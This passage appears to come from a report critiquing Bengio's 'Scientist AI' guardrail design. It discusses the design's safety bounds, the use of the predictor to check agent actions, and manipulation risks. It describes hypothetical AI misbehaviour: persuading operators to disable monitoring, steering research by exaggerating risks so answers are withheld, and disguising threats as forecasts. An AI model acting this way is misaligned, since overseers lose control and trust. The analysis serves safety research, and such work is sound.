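Most independent criticism addresses the 2025 versions. *A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary* examines an earlier theorem about guardrails by Bengio and collaborators. Under that theorem, the true risk of harm is very probably no higher than the most pessimistic estimate among the theories that fit the data well. The guarantee requires the true theory to be among those the system considers, and fails completely otherwise. For a system that answers questions about everything, checking this condition would mean checking that its whole model of the world is adequate, which the paper points out is the same safety problem again.

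The 2026 bound avoids the condition by measuring danger against the ideal posterior instead of reality. This makes the guarantee weaker, because the paper excludes honest mistakes that the ideal posterior would also make. Suppose a new drug causes heart failure after ten years and nothing in the data indicates this. The predictor rates the drug as safe and patients die, but the predictor doesn't count as dangerous because the ideal posterior would have rated the drug the same way.

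*Some Thoughts on Bengio’s Scientist AI* argues that a system can't learn what causes what without acting. If patients who take a drug live longer, the drug may have helped them, or doctors may have given it to the healthier patients. The objection is too strong, because the predictor can learn from other people's experiments, including randomised trials. But it can't run the experiment that would settle a new question. The scaffold could search databases or run simulations for it, as long as nobody trained the predictor on the effects of those actions.

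The same essay warns that a system asked how to cure cancer might recommend building an agent to do it. Scientist AI is less exposed to this risk than a tool that writes plans, because it only judges statements that someone else supplies. Yet a simple program could use it to rate a million plans and then carry out the one it rates highest. According to *A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary*, no theorem about training can prevent people from doing this, so governance has to set the limit.

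Bengio and colleagues exclude deliberate misuse and agents built on top of the predictor from their argument. They also assume that nobody has chosen the data or the starting assumptions to steer the answers. Their guarantee covers one predictor at a time, so it doesn't apply to the hundred copies in the previous section whose forecasts jointly bring down the banks.

LawZero nevertheless expects checking agents to be one of the predictor's main uses. In *AI Safety*, Bengio and Qinghua Lu describe an agent that proposes to install a software patch. The predictor estimates whether the patch will fix the fault, interrupt an essential service or create a new weakness, and the system compares these estimates with limits set in advance. They would combine the predictor with independent checks, access controls and human approval. This is sensible for a component whose safety rests on untested assumptions,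 because a dishonest estimate wouldn't be enough on its own to let a harmful action through.

### Persuasion, manipulation and threats

The design addresses manipulation more directly than any other problem, because the predictor gets no credit for any effect on its readers. Lu and Bengio write that the design removes the predictor's incentives to manipulate people, which is accurate for the incentives in training. The trained network might still manipulate people, and in the safety bound that possibility depends on *C*_bad and *R*_shell.

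The form of the answers also helps, because a probability has no tone and can't overwhelm a doctor with dozens of claims. The explanation that comes with it leaves more room for selective emphasis, since the Explainer selects which statements to mention. Operators worried about this could show the doctor only the probability, but that would make mistakes harder for the doctor to notice.

An oracle is useful because its true answers persuade people, and the design isn't meant to prevent that. It can block some harmful cases, because the designers may include a particular result of persuasion in *H*. One of the paper's examples of harm is a system that persuades its operators to disable monitoring. If an operator asked whether internet access would improve the predictor's accuracy, the guardrail could withhold a truthful "yes".

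Manipulation through withheld answers is harder to deal with. In the section on persuasion, an oracle steered research money away from gene therapy by declining to answer questions about it. A predictor could do the same by exaggerating the risks of such answers, so that the guardrail withheld them. The bound would hardly reflect this, because it is measured against a system that never answers anything. Operators would still need the comparison between fields suggested in the section on persuasion.

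The paper doesn't discuss threats, but its predictor has two of the safeguards from this report's section on threats. It has no stake in what people do, and it keeps no memory between questions. Because it answers only with a probability, it also can't state a demand. If it had a hidden aim, though, it could still disguise a threat as a forecast.
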